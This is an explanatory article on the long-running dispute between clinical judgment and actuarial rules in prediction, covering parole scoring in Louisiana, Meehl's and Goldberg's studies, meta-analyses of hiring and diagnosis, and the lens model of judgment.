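# Clinical versus actuarial prediction, and what it shows about deferring to human judgment on the spot

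## What is the dispute, and why does it bear on leaving decisions to people?

Clinical versus actuarial prediction is a dispute in psychology and statistics about how best to forecast what will happen in a particular case. In clinical prediction a knowledgeable person judges the facts, while in actuarial prediction the forecaster puts them through a fixed procedure, such as a points table or an equation, and accepts the result. Researchers have compared the two since the 1920s, on parole, medical diagnosis, college grades, bankruptcy and much else. The dispute matters outside psychology because people often argue for leaving decisions to human judgment on the assumption that someone close to a case knows things that no fixed procedure can take into account.

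Two parole cases from Louisiana show why the dispute matters. In 2021 Alonzo Allen came before the state's parole board. He had received a 40-year sentence in 2012 on drug and gun charges and had twice before had his parole revoked. The state's computerized risk score, TIGER, put him at moderate risk of reoffending. According to ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, the warden of Allen's prison praised his work on his addictions and told the board that Allen had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. One board member asked Allen whether the score might be wrong. Allen said it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him.

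Calvin Alexander had the same score, a similar record and a hearing date in September 2024, but the board never heard him. A 2024 law lets only prisoners with a low-risk score seek parole, and two months before the hearing officials wrote to tell Alexander, who was 70 and nearly blind, that he no longer qualified. The score is based mostly on a prisoner's past (the offenses, work history, age at first arrest, earlier parole revocations) and does not count any effort to reform in prison. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically bar so many prisoners from parole. In May 2026, Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026), in *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*, still described the board's power as largely ceded to an algorithm.

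Allen kept to the terms of his parole for nearly four years after his release, but this does not show that the board was right and the score wrong. A risk score places a prisoner in a group of whom, say, 40 in 100 will reoffend, and Allen may have been one of the other 60. Nobody will learn what Alexander would have done. To find out whether boards or scores predict better, a researcher needs many cases, both sets of predictions and an agreed definition of failure.

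### The terms of the dispute

*Clinical judgment* means combining the facts of a case in one's head, alone or in discussion, to reach a prediction. The name comes from clinical psychology, but loan officers and admissions committees exercise clinical judgment too. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes an elaborate example from parole decisions in Pennsylvania in the late 1970s. Prison staff made a recommendation, a case analyst reviewed it, an interviewer met the prisoner and made a further recommendation, and the board decided. The interviewer also rated each prisoner's risk of future crime on a numerical scale. Although these ratings were numbers, they were still clinical judgments because the interviewer reached them by thinking about the case.

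*Mechanical prediction* combines the facts by a fixed procedure, or *rule*, that always gives the same answer for the same data. One public example comes from the federal parole system in the United States. The U.S. Parole Commission's *Paroling policy guidelines* (2013) gives each prisoner a "salient factor score" from 0 to 10. A prisoner with no prior convictions gets 3 points, a prisoner with one conviction gets 2, a prisoner with two or three gets 1, and a prisoner with four or more gets none. Other items add the remaining points. A grid then uses the score and the seriousness of the offense to give the customary range of time served. For an offense in the fifth of eight categories, the range is 24 to 36 months for a prisoner with 8 or more points and 60 to 72 months for a prisoner with 3 or fewer. Two officials who apply the scoring manual correctly to the same file will get the same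 total.

*Actuarial prediction* is mechanical prediction based on recorded relations between facts and outcomes, as an insurer's tables are based on records of who died at what age. The U.S. Parole Commission (2002) describes the salient factor score as an actuarial device. A points table that a committee drew up from its own opinions and never checked against outcomes would be mechanical but not actuarial. Many authors ignore this distinction and call both kinds "statistical" or "actuarial".

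The federal guidelines also contain a sentence that could sum up one side of the dispute: "clinical evaluation of risk may override this predictive aid." An *override* is a decision that goes against the rule's recommendation. Federal parole officials may override their score when they think the circumstances warrant it, but the Louisiana board may not override a moderate or high score.

To score either method, researchers check its predictions against a chosen outcome, called the *criterion*. The Pennsylvania board counted a parolee as a failure for committing a crime, absconding, or committing a technical violation of the terms of parole, and a method could be good at predicting one of these and poor at another. The person making the decision also may not be trying to predict the criterion. Tony Marabella, a former judge who sat on the Louisiana board until 2024, told ProPublica that he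 cared more about what prisoners had accomplished than about a moderate score. A board member who frees a prisoner because he has earned it may still accept the forecast.

The simplest measure of success is the *hit rate*, the share of predictions that turn out correct, but a high hit rate proves little on its own. If three parolees in four stay out of trouble, anyone who predicts success for every prisoner will have a hit rate of 75% without knowing anything about them. A fair test therefore compares two methods on the same cases.

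### Gathering facts and combining them

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the dispute its modern form in 1954, in a short book called *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He separated collecting facts about a case from combining them into a prediction, two activities that much of the dispute, before and since, has confused. Grove and Lloyd (2006), in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, call this distinction crucial, and the rest of the literature depends on it.

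Grove and Meehl (1996) point out in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that all four pairings of data and method occur, although people often assume that test scores go with equations, and interviews and life histories with human judgment. The table uses Grove and Meehl's examples. The Rorschach is the inkblot test, the MMPI is a long personality questionnaire, and a regression equation is a weighted sum whose weights come from past cases.

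| | A person combines the facts informally | A fixed procedure combines the facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Test scores** | A psychologist reads a Rorschach or MMPI profile and forms an impression | A regression equation turns the scores into a prediction |
| **Life history, interviews, observation** | A team discusses a social worker's case history and draws its conclusions | Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck's tables predict delinquency from facts about a young person's life |

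The dispute is over whether to combine facts by human judgment or by a fixed rule. Someone who thinks interviews reveal more than tests has an opinion about which facts to collect, and can hold it while preferring either way of combining them. Grove and Meehl add that most actual decisions use both kinds of fact and combine them informally.

A rule can therefore use what people notice. Grove and Meehl see no difficulty in entering a skilled clinician's rating into an equation, or a nurse's note that a patient seemed "withdrawn". In Louisiana, the score could include every prisoner's effort, rated from one to five by the warden. Human observation would then be an input, and the open question would be whether a human should also combine the information.

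The line between clinical and actuarial prediction is not perfectly sharp. Dawes and colleagues raise the case of a clinician who reports an overall impression, a "gestalt". One could enter the impression into the equation as one more fact, but the clinician has already combined many smaller facts in their head to form it. Nearly every input to a rule involves a little of this, since someone had to decide what counted as a prior conviction or an uncooperative patient. The distinction still applies whenever someone has to turn a definite set of recorded facts into a prediction.

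### Why "we use both" does not settle it

Practitioners often reply that they use both methods and that the two complement each other. Grove and Meehl accept this as a description of how people learn. A committee can study the statistics of its past decisions and choose better next time. The designers of a formula can ask the committee what it noticed in the cases where it beat the formula, and add that.

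The reply fails when the two methods disagree about a case that someone must decide now. Grove and Meehl imagine Jones, an applicant to dental school. An equation predicts that he will do well, and the dean's committee, looking at the same facts, predicts that he will do poorly. The school must either admit or reject him, so it has to act on one prediction and set the other aside, and it has good reason to want to know which method is right more often. In 1957, Meehl had already asked, as a practical question, when a clinician should use his head instead of the formula.

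A school that uses both the committee and the equation still needs a policy on whose prediction stands when the two conflict. It could average the committee's rating with the equation's output, always with the same weights. By the definitions above, that average is itself a mechanical prediction with the committee's opinion among its inputs, and it will go against the committee on some applicants. Or the school could follow the equation except when the committee feels strongly. Then the committee has the last word, and someone needs to check whether its exceptions do better than the equation would have done. The best candidates for exceptions are cases with a rare, decisive fact that the rule leaves out, which the literature calls a broken leg. The federal parole guidelines and the Louisiana legislature also set policies on whose prediction stands. These policies differ, and the choice among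 them depends partly on evidence.

### The argument for the person on the spot

The phrase "on the spot" comes from economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued against central planning because much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows of a machine standing idle. A planner cannot get such knowledge from statistics, because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. So the planner must leave the decision to the "man on the spot". People who borrow this argument tend to forget that Hayek also allowed for someone else to decide, with the active cooperation of the person who has the knowledge.

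The shipper could tell you about the steamer if you asked in time, but the philosopher Michael Polanyi described a deeper obstacle, *tacit knowledge*, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." We can pick out a familiar face among a million without being able to explain how. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) gives the rule for staying upright on a bicycle, which relates the curve the rider must steer to the speed and angle of tilt, and remarks that nobody learns to ride by memorizing it. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can see the shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Their teachers can show them examples, but the students have to discover for themselves what to look for, and afterwards they cannot say what it was either. Polanyi's explanation is that we focus on the whole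 that the clues make up and are only dimly aware of the clues themselves.

These examples make it hard to deny that tacit knowledge exists, but they do not show that parole boards have it. A board member who lacks it may still feel sure of their judgment for years, because mistakes in parole decisions are less obvious than a cyclist falling over.

Put together, Hayek's and Polanyi's points yield an argument for letting a person's decision stand in place of the rule's. It has four steps:

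1. The person has *private information*, meaning that he or she can observe things about the case that nobody has given the rule.
2. The person cannot pass this information on in words, so nobody can simply add it to the rule.
3. The information improves the decisions that the person actually makes.
4. The improvement outweighs the person's errors and the other costs of leaving the decision to a person.

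Allen's hearing clearly satisfies step 1. Step 2 is more doubtful, because the warden told the board in words much of what it knew about Allen. A count of completed classes could easily be included in a score. If something in Allen's case couldn't be put into words, it was more likely his manner in the room, or whatever the warden had learned from living alongside him.

A made-up example helps to separate steps 3 and 4, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a rule is right about 70 prisoners in 100. A board that may override it uses private information, which the rule lacks, to correct 10 of the 30 mistakes. But with the same confidence, the board also overrides the rule in 15 cases where the rule was right. The board is therefore right about only 65 prisoners in 100, and its hearings take hours as well. Every member could truthfully describe cases in which they saw something the rule had missed,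 but the rule alone would still have served the prisoners and the public better, as far as accuracy goes.

The same question arises when a machine can either act on its own estimate of what a person wants or wait for the person to decide. Whether waiting is better depends on what the person knows that the machine doesn't, and on how often the person makes mistakes in using that knowledge.

Studies that compare clinical with mechanical prediction bear mainly on steps 3 and 4. They measure how often the judge's predictions come true, and seldom what the judge privately knows or whether the judge could have written it down. How much a comparison reveals about the person on the spot depends on what information each side had, and Dawes and colleagues sort the studies on that basis. In some, the person and the rule get identical facts, so private information can't affect the result. The result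 shows only how well people combine the facts, and therefore how large the errors in step 4 are likely to be. In others, the person gets everything the rule gets plus additional information, often from an interview. These two designs account for the vast majority of the studies, and Dawes and colleagues found none in which the person had less information than the rule.

Only the design that gives the person extra facts tests step 3, and its results are easier to interpret when the person does not beat the rule. If the rule predicts at least as well as the person, a lack of information can't explain the result. Either the extra facts were worthless or the person made too many mistakes in using them, and both explanations weaken the case for human judgment. If the person predicts better, the reason might be skill in combining the facts or merely having more of them. In the second case, a rule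 that included the same facts might have done as well, provided that someone could put them into a form the rule can use.

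## How often do simple rules match or beat experts, and by how much?

The earliest comparison Grove and Meehl know of, from 1928, concerned parole. The sociologist Ernest Burgess checked the records of 3,000 people paroled from three Illinois prisons for 21 facts, such as the type of crime, the sentence, the prisoner's age and the number of earlier offenses. Expert opinion had already sorted these facts into good and bad signs. Burgess gave each sign the same weight and made a prediction from the total. Three prison psychiatrists with access to all 21 facts also made predictions.

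The psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than Burgess's count about who would succeed on parole, but much less accurate about who would fail, and they left a sizable share of the cases undecided. Grove and Meehl treat the study as favoring the count, which seems right. Forecasters who can skip the hardest cases should do better on the rest, so the psychiatrists' small lead on the successes is weak evidence in their favor.

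A 1941 study by Wittman had a more lopsided result. It compared two ways of predicting how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Wittman's scale combined 30 ratings from each patient's social history and psychiatric examination, weighted by the importance earlier studies had given each item. The psychiatric staff met before treatment and predicted the outcome by discussion. The scale was correct for 90% of the 56 patients who recovered fully, and the staff for 52%. For the 139 who did not improve at all, the figures were 85% and 49%. Over all five grades of outcome, the scale was correct about 81% of the time and the staff about 45%.

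The true gap may have been wider, because the therapy staff judged the outcomes at their own meeting and probably knew something about the earlier predictions. The ratings that went into the scale were also subjective, such as whether the patient's character was more "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic". Psychiatrists formed impressions like this every day, and the impressions evidently carried some information, since a fixed scale based on them predicted well.

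When Meehl reviewed the field in 1954, there were about 20 studies comparing clinicians with actuarial rules, depending on how one treats borderline cases. He scored only one in favor of the clinicians. The next year a critic showed that its statistics were inflated, which made it a tie. By 1957 Meehl counted 27 studies, of which 17 favored the rule, 10 were ties and none favored the clinician. According to Grove and Meehl, later studies had roughly the same proportions for decades.

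### What makes a comparison fair

A tally like Meehl's is reliable only if its studies compare the two methods fairly. Both methods have to predict the same outcome for the same people, including the difficult cases. Whoever decides how each case turned out should not know the predictions. The rule should have no facts that the judge lacks. If the judge has extra facts, the comparison can still be evidence against the judge, for the reason given at the end of the previous section.

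A fair comparison with the judge also requires *cross-validation*, which means testing the formula on cases other than those used to set its weights. Statisticians usually choose the weights to fit a batch of past cases as closely as possible, so the weights partly reflect chance. If the three best workers in a small office all happen to be left-handed, a formula that includes handedness will give credit for it. The formula will then look excellent in that office and do worse in the next one. The accuracy a formula loses on new cases is called *shrinkage*.

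The danger is greatest when there are many facts about each of only a few people. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 review of hiring and admissions studies by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, includes a sample of 35 employees. A formula using interviews, tests, exercises and biographical data had a correlation of .78 with their job performance, while the assessors' predictions had a correlation of .35. (A correlation of 0 means the predictions are no guide to the outcome, and 1 means they track it perfectly.) The formula's correlation would probably be lower for another 35 employees. Burgess's count hardly had this problem, because he fixed the list of signs in advance, fitted no weights and had 3,000 cases.

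### Goldberg's rule for psychosis and neurosis

*Diagnosticians vs. diagnostic signs* (Goldberg, 1965) tested whether clinical psychologists could tell from a psychiatric patient's MMPI profile alone if the patient was psychotic or neurotic. Clinical psychologists regarded this kind of problem as their own. The MMPI, the personality questionnaire from the previous section, gives scores on about a dozen scales. Psychologists learn to read these scores as a whole, considering how a high score on one scale changes the meaning of another.

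The rule that became famous uses five of the scales:

L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt

L measures the tendency to present oneself too favorably, Pa paranoia, Sc schizophrenic symptoms, Hy hysteria, and Pt anxious and obsessive worry. A total of 45 or more means "psychotic" and a lower total means "neurotic". Suppose a patient scores 50 on L, 65 on Pa, 70 on Sc, 75 on Hy and 80 on Pt. The first three add up to 185 and the last two to 155, so the total is the difference, 30, and the rule classifies the patient as neurotic. The rule works only for choosing between these two diagnoses. Someone with the average score of 50 on all five scales would get a total of 50 and be classified as psychotic.

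Goldberg tried the rule on 861 new profiles and gave the same profiles to 29 judges, some experienced clinicians and others still in training. The rule diagnosed 70% of the patients correctly, and the judges averaged 62%. The rule therefore got about 69 more diagnoses right than the average judge, but it still got about 258 wrong.

The judges had never practiced this exact task with feedback, whereas the rule came from cases with known diagnoses. To test whether such practice would close the gap, Goldberg and his colleague Leonard Rorer gave judges packets of new profiles with the correct diagnosis on the back of each. After 4,000 practice judgments, none of the judges had reached the rule's 70%. Ordinary experience would presumably have helped even less, since clinicians seldom learn the right answer so quickly or reliably.

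The psychologists and the rule had the same information, so Goldberg's study can't show whether a psychologist who could also talk to the patient would have done better than 62%. Goldberg later used the same judgments to model how the psychologists judged, which bears on why simple rules do so well.

### The review of 136 studies

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies by putting them on a common scale. The best-known one in this dispute is by William Grove. Grove and Meehl summarized it in 1996, and Grove and four colleagues published it in full in 2000 as *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. It covers 136 studies of predictions about health or human behavior, published in English since the 1920s, each reporting at least one human prediction and one mechanical one. Together they provide 617 separate comparisons. The judges ranged from people with perhaps a high school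 education to medical specialists, and the rules ranged from a single cut-off on one score to early artificial intelligence.

Grove excluded studies in which the two methods made predictions about different people, or in which each method used information that was unavailable to the other. Grove also excluded comparisons like the one in Burgess's study, in which the clinicians could leave cases undecided and the rule could not, unless the undecided cases could be counted as a middle level of risk. In most of the remaining studies, the clinicians had all the information the rule used, and more.

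For each study, Grove took the median difference in accuracy between the clinicians and the rules. A difference of at least 0.1 on the common scale counted as a win, and anything smaller as a tie. In the 1996 summary of 136 studies, the rules won 64, the clinicians won 8, and 64 were ties. The text of the 2000 article gives 63 wins for the rules and 65 ties, with the same 8 wins for the clinicians, but the table in that article matches the 1996 summary.

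Grove and Meehl translate a difference of 0.1 as a hit rate of 60% for the rule against 50% for the clinician, or a correlation of .57 against .50. The scale gives more weight to differences near the top, where improvement is harder, so 95% against 90% is also a difference of about 0.1. Goldberg's 70% against 62% comes to roughly 0.085, so the most famous win for a rule in this literature would, by itself, count as a tie. The rule would have needed a hit rate of a little over 71% to win.

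The ties therefore include any advantage to either side smaller than about ten percentage points in the middle of the range. An eight-point advantage would matter a good deal to a hospital that diagnoses thousands of patients a year. But ties are probably more common than they appear in Grove's analysis, which had to leave out studies whose authors reported only that the two methods "did not differ significantly", without giving figures.

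According to the 2000 article, the rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians did in 6% to 16%. Even with the figures most favorable to clinicians, the rules did substantially better about twice as often.

Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which clinicians excel, but the eight studies that favored clinicians did not cluster in any field or profession and had no obvious feature in common. They attributed these exceptions to chance, combined with the extra information that clinicians often had. Chance could plausibly produce a few odd results among 136 studies, but it could not explain why 64 studies favored the actuarial method by more than the 0.1 mark and only 8 favored clinicians by that much. If the two methods were equally good everywhere, those two numbers would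 be about the same.

The clinicians' experience and years of training made little or no difference to how well they did against the rule. The type of rule mattered somewhat more. Weighted sums did best and unweighted sums of raw scores did less well, so the data don't support the idea that any formula will do.

### Mental health, hiring and admissions

Grove's review combines very different tasks, and later reviews have covered narrower fields. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues, covers only predictions by mental health practitioners. The team searched 56 years of research and found 67 studies, from which they extracted 92 effect sizes (measures of the difference in accuracy between the two methods). Statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall, with an advantage of 13% in the most stringent sample of 48 effect sizes.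 The size of the advantage varied with what the practitioners were predicting, the setting, the type of formula and the amount of information available. The 13% figure is close to Grove's figure of about 10%, but the two reviews draw on much of the same literature, so they aren't independent confirmations.

For hiring and admissions, Kuncel and colleagues used stricter conditions than Grove had. Each study had to compare a rule with people who combined the same facts to predict the same outcome. When a study offered several comparisons, the team chose the one in which the rule and the people had the most similar information, and never one in which the rule had more. They also excluded formulas whose developers had chosen the facts after seeing which ones worked. That left 17 studies with 25 samples of employees or students.

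The table shows the average correlation between predictions and outcomes. The rule has two columns because there are two ways to adjust for shrinkage. The first estimates how well a formula would predict once its weights had been refined on plenty of data. The second is a stricter adjustment, which estimates how well weights derived from one group of people would predict outcomes for another.

| Outcome (number of samples) | Human judgment | Rule with refined weights | Rule on the next batch |
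|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance (9) | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Advancement at work (5) | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Success in job training (2) | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| College or graduate grades (6) | .48 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic success (3) | .46 | .47 | .46 |

For job performance, Kuncel and colleagues describe the gap between .28 and .44 as an improvement of more than 50%, which is arithmetically correct but sounds like a bigger difference than a manager would notice. If predictions and performance both follow a bell curve, predictions that correlate .28 with performance would identify the better performer in about 59 of 100 random pairs of employees. With a correlation of .44, they would do so in about 65, or about 63 with the harsher estimate of .40. That difference would be useful to a firm that hires hundreds of people, but too small for an individual interviewer to see.

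On the harsher estimate, the rule's advantage disappears for advancement at work and for academic success other than grades. The near-tie for academic success depends heavily on one study of 38 graduate students, in which faculty ratings reached a correlation of .74 and the formula only .54. Without that study, the average for human judgment falls from .46 to about .38. It is one of the few cases in the table's data where people clearly won. The faculty may have done better because they knew the students well, but with so few students the result may also be luck.

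All of these correlations are probably too low. Researchers can measure the performance only of people who were hired or admitted, and those people are harder to rank than the full pool of applicants. Performance is also often measured by supervisors' ratings, which are unreliable. Kuncel and colleagues lacked the data to correct for either problem, but they think doing so would widen the gap between the methods.

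### Medical diagnosis, where the result is different

The review least favorable to rules is about diagnosis. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, looked for studies in which doctors and a rule classified the same patients at about the same point in their care, and an objective test or follow-up then established who had the disease. The rule had to be derived statistically and tested on patients other than those used to derive it. From 10,155 titles, they found 31 eligible studies, with 46 comparisons covering 13 conditions, most often blood clots in the lung or leg.

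Sanders and colleagues used two measures instead of a single hit rate. They counted how many patients each method cleared (classified as free of the disease) and how many of those patients turned out to have it. A good rule should clear many patients, which spares them further tests, and miss few who have the disease. The rule did not do better than the doctors on both measures in any of the 46 comparisons.

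Five of the comparisons involved doctors who could see the rule's result. In 7 of the other 41, by the paper's figures, the rule did better on one measure and no worse on the other. In 16 there was no clear difference on either measure, and in 4 one method missed fewer patients while the other cleared more. In the remaining 14, the doctors did better on at least one measure and worse on neither. These results should not be treated as a simple tally of 14 to 7, because some of the comparisons share the same doctors and patients, and one of the rule's seven successes comes from a study of 18 people with injured ankles. Even so, they are very different from Grove's results, in which rules did better 64 times and clinicians 8 times.

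Sanders and colleagues think that most of the differences between methods come from where each one draws the line between sick and well. In their data on 587 children with sore throats, one rule with the strictest cut-off caught 99% of the streptococcal infections but cleared only 3% of the children. With a looser cut-off, the same rule caught only 18% of the infections but cleared 91% of the children. The doctors were in between, catching 72% and clearing 48%. Whether either version of the rule is better or worse than the doctors depends on how many needless treatments are worth accepting to avoid one missed infection.

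Where a method draws the line between positive and negative can't explain every difference in accuracy. In a study of 405 patients with suspected clots in the leg, the doctors caught 76% of the clots and correctly cleared 89% of the patients without one, while a widely used score managed 62% and 72%. Moving the line raises one figure and lowers the other, so it can't make a method worse on both. In a study of 310 adults with sore throats, by contrast, a rule caught all 15 infections while the doctors caught about 8, and the rule cleared nearly as many people as they did. Sanders and colleagues count that comparison as showing no clear difference, because so few patients were infected. The doctors probably also knew that every patient would have a throat swab, which gave them less reason to be careful.

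Sanders and colleagues also judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. Some flaws could favor the rule, for example when researchers worked out its score afterwards and may already have known who was ill. Others may have helped the doctors, who in many studies filled in a form that prompted them to look for the signs the rule uses. Doctors in a busy emergency department may not do that.

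Researchers can get around the problem of the dividing line by moving the rule's line until the rule is exactly as cautious as the doctors, then comparing the two. *Comparison of Statistical and Clinical Predictions of Functional Outcome after Ischemic Stroke* (Thompson, Murray and colleagues, 2014) did this with 931 stroke patients in Edinburgh. Eighteen doctors saw the patients during routine care and predicted how disabled each would be in six months. The researchers then applied five published formulas, developed using data from patients elsewhere, to facts the doctors had recorded.

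The doctors identified 44% of the patients who would be dead or dependent on others after six months. The formulas identified between 38% and 45% when their cutoffs were set to raise false alarms as rarely as the doctors did. The two methods therefore performed about equally well, though both missed more than half of the bad outcomes. Fully trained doctors were no more accurate than those still in training.

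The subject alone can't explain why diagnosis differs from parole and hiring, because Grove's review included medical studies and found no special advantage for doctors. In the later reviews, the doctors had examined their patients and often had a form to guide them, while the formulas were tested on new patients, where shrinkage lowers their accuracy. Sanders and colleagues required this kind of testing, whereas the 1996 summary of Grove's review doesn't list cross-validation among its conditions. Any of these differences could have narrowed the gap, and the published comparisons don't allow anyone to separate their effects. For diagnosis at the bedside, it seems safest to say that doctors and published rules are about equally accurate, with large variation from one disease and one rule to another.

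### Objections to the scorekeeping

The psychologist Robert Holt, the most persistent critic of Meehl's tally, argued from 1958 onward that many of the studies were unfair to the clinician. The researchers chose the facts, often test scores that the clinician would not have relied on alone, and asked for predictions of something the clinician had never studied, such as college grades. The formula, however, was based on past cases in which the outcome was known. Holt called the clinicians' predictions in such studies "naive" clinical prediction. He wanted researchers to test a "sophisticated" version, in which clinicians would first study what success in the job requires, choose their methods accordingly, and learn from a trial run.

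Holt had a point about early studies such as Goldberg's, in which judges read profiles without seeing the patients. But judges in the practice study received the known outcomes that Holt said they lacked, and the gap remained. The hiring studies are even harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the assessors knew the jobs and the organizations and had extensive information on the applicants, in many cases more than the formula used. They were paid to predict job performance, and the formulas still predicted it better.

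The medical studies fit Holt's view better. The doctors in Edinburgh were doing their normal work with their own patients, and they did as well as the formulas. So Holt's criticism may explain part of the rule's advantage in some fields, but it does not explain why the assessors benefited so little from working in their own organization with plenty of information.

Another complaint, and a fair one, is that the slogan "rules beat experts" leaves out the ties, which are nearly half of Grove's studies. The evidence supports the claim that rules usually do at least as well as experts, and often better. Grove and Meehl reply that a tie should count for the rule, because a rule is generally cheaper. A clerk can add up a points table in a minute, while a case conference takes the time of several professionals.

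The strength of this reply depends on whether the professional's work is needed for anything besides the prediction. A parole board that holds hearings only to predict reoffending could use a formula instead and save the cost of the hearings. In Edinburgh the doctors had to examine the patients anyway, to treat them and to collect the facts the formulas needed, so making predictions added almost no work. The formulas would also have needed adjusting before use there, since four of the five underestimated the risk of a bad outcome and the other overestimated it. A hospital in that position has little reason to switch to a formula that is only as accurate as its doctors.

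Ties also bear on whether to defer to the person on the spot. In most of Grove's studies, the clinicians had information that the rule did not, so a tie does not reflect especially well on their judgment. The effect of interviews and other extra information needs separate examination.

The reviews also omit many subjects. Grove's covers only health and human behavior, which excludes the weather, horse races and the prices of goods. Outside those limits, Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, describe a formula that accounts for 83% of the variation in the auction price of mature red Bordeaux and does better than expert tasters. But people retell such examples because they are striking, and a collection of them can't replace a systematic search, which would also turn up the formulas that failed.

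A more serious gap comes from how researchers choose their problems. To compare a rule with a judge, they need many similar cases, the same facts recorded for each, and an outcome they can check later. Parole, college grades and blood clots meet these requirements. The manager in Hayek's example, who knows of a machine standing idle this week, makes decisions that rarely leave such records, and nobody has a points table to test against that manager's judgment.

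## Why do simple rules do so well, and how much tacit knowledge do judges show?

The 29 psychologists in Goldberg's study predicted less accurately than a sum of five test scores, but their hit rate of 62% doesn't explain why. They may have relied on the wrong scales. They may have had sound ideas about the scales but applied them inconsistently across profiles. Or they may have seen something real in the profiles that the sum leaves out, but not enough to make up for their mistakes. The *lens model*, which grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work in the 1950s, lets researchers measure each of these separately.

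### The lens model

Imagine an admissions officer who predicts the grades of 200 students from a few recorded facts, such as test scores and earlier grades. Researchers call these facts *cues*. The officer can see the future grades only through the cues, as if through a lens.

Once the real grades are in, a researcher can find the weighted sum of the cues that comes closest to them, and another weighted sum of the same cues that comes closest to the officer's predictions. The second is called the *model of the judge*, and a researcher can build it without knowing any student's real grades. Psychologists call replacing a judge with such a model *bootstrapping*.

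Neither formula fits perfectly, so each leaves a remainder for every student. Four correlations describe the situation:

- Re is the correlation between the best formula's predictions and the outcomes. It measures how predictable the outcome is from the cues.
- Rs is the correlation between the model of the judge and the judge's actual predictions. It usually goes by the name of consistency.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high when the judge weights the cues roughly as the best formula does.
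- C is the correlation between the two remainders. It is high if the officer is more hopeful than their own formula about the very students who go on to beat the best formula's prediction.

The judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between predictions and outcomes, is then

accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Rs²) × √(1 − Re²)

This is algebra, and it holds for good and bad judges alike. If predictions and outcomes are each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the part of the predictions that follows the formula has a standard deviation of Rs, and the remainder has one of √(1 − Rs²). The same is true of the outcomes, with Re in place of Rs. The way statisticians fit such formulas makes the remainders uncorrelated with the cues. Predictions and outcomes can therefore correlate only through the parts that follow the formulas, which gives the first term, or through the remainders, which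 gives the second.

Suppose the officer has a G of .9, an Re of .7, an Rs of .75 and a C of .1. The first term is .9 × .7 × .75, or about .47. The second is .1 × .66 × .71, or about .05. Adding the two gives the officer's accuracy, about .52.

The model of the judge gives the same prediction whenever the cues are the same, so its Rs is 1 and the second term disappears. Its accuracy is G × Re, or .63. The officer's own policy, written down and applied mechanically, predicts more accurately than the officer does. The formula fitted to outcomes would do better still, at .70.

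Inconsistency lowers this officer's accuracy by about .16, and whatever C represents raises it by only .05. The officer would need a C of about .33 to match the model.

### What C can and can't measure

C is the closest thing in this framework to a measure of tacit knowledge, because it measures accuracy that a weighted sum of the recorded cues doesn't explain. A judge might have a high C because they notice something nobody recorded, or because they grasp how the cues fit together, which is how Polanyi thought people recognize faces. But C can also be high for less interesting reasons.

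The accounting researcher Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers predicted 74% of the firms correctly, and the models of the officers 72%. Of the officers, 77% beat their own models, which looked like a rare case of experts knowing something a formula couldn't express. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, so he rescaled them and fitted the models again. After the rescaling, 72% of the models beat the officers. Changing the scale was enough to capture in a formula most of what the officers had known about extreme ratios.

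C can also miss tacit knowledge, because some of it ends up in the other terms. A psychologist who can't say how much weight they give to each MMPI scale may still weight the scales well, and this shows up in G. The model of the judge then recovers those weights from the psychologist's ratings. So a researcher can sometimes build a rule from knowledge people can't put into words, by watching what they do. This weakens the second step of the argument for the person on the spot, which assumes that such knowledge can't go into a rule.

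Judges also use tacit knowledge to identify the cues. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which expert doctors examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then fatal. The doctors coded the features of each slide and also rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the coded features modestly predicted survival. Reading a slide surely takes a trained eye, as Polanyi's X-rays do. The doctors had this skill but lost its benefit when they combined the features in their heads. Dawes thinks people are typically good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find.

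### Goldberg's models of the 29 psychologists

In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), Goldberg went back to the 861 MMPI profiles. Each psychologist had rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of 11 MMPI scores to each psychologist's ratings, then compared the ratings and the models' predictions with the actual diagnoses.

| Source of the predictions | Correlation with diagnosis |
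|---|---|
| Best weighted sum of all 11 scores | .46 |
| The five-scale rule | .44 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | .43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | .39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | .35 |
| Model of that average | .33 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | .31 |
| Typical psychologist | .28 |

The models were more accurate than 25 of the 29 psychologists, although the typical gain was only .03. To cross-validate them, Goldberg fitted each model to a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, and the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

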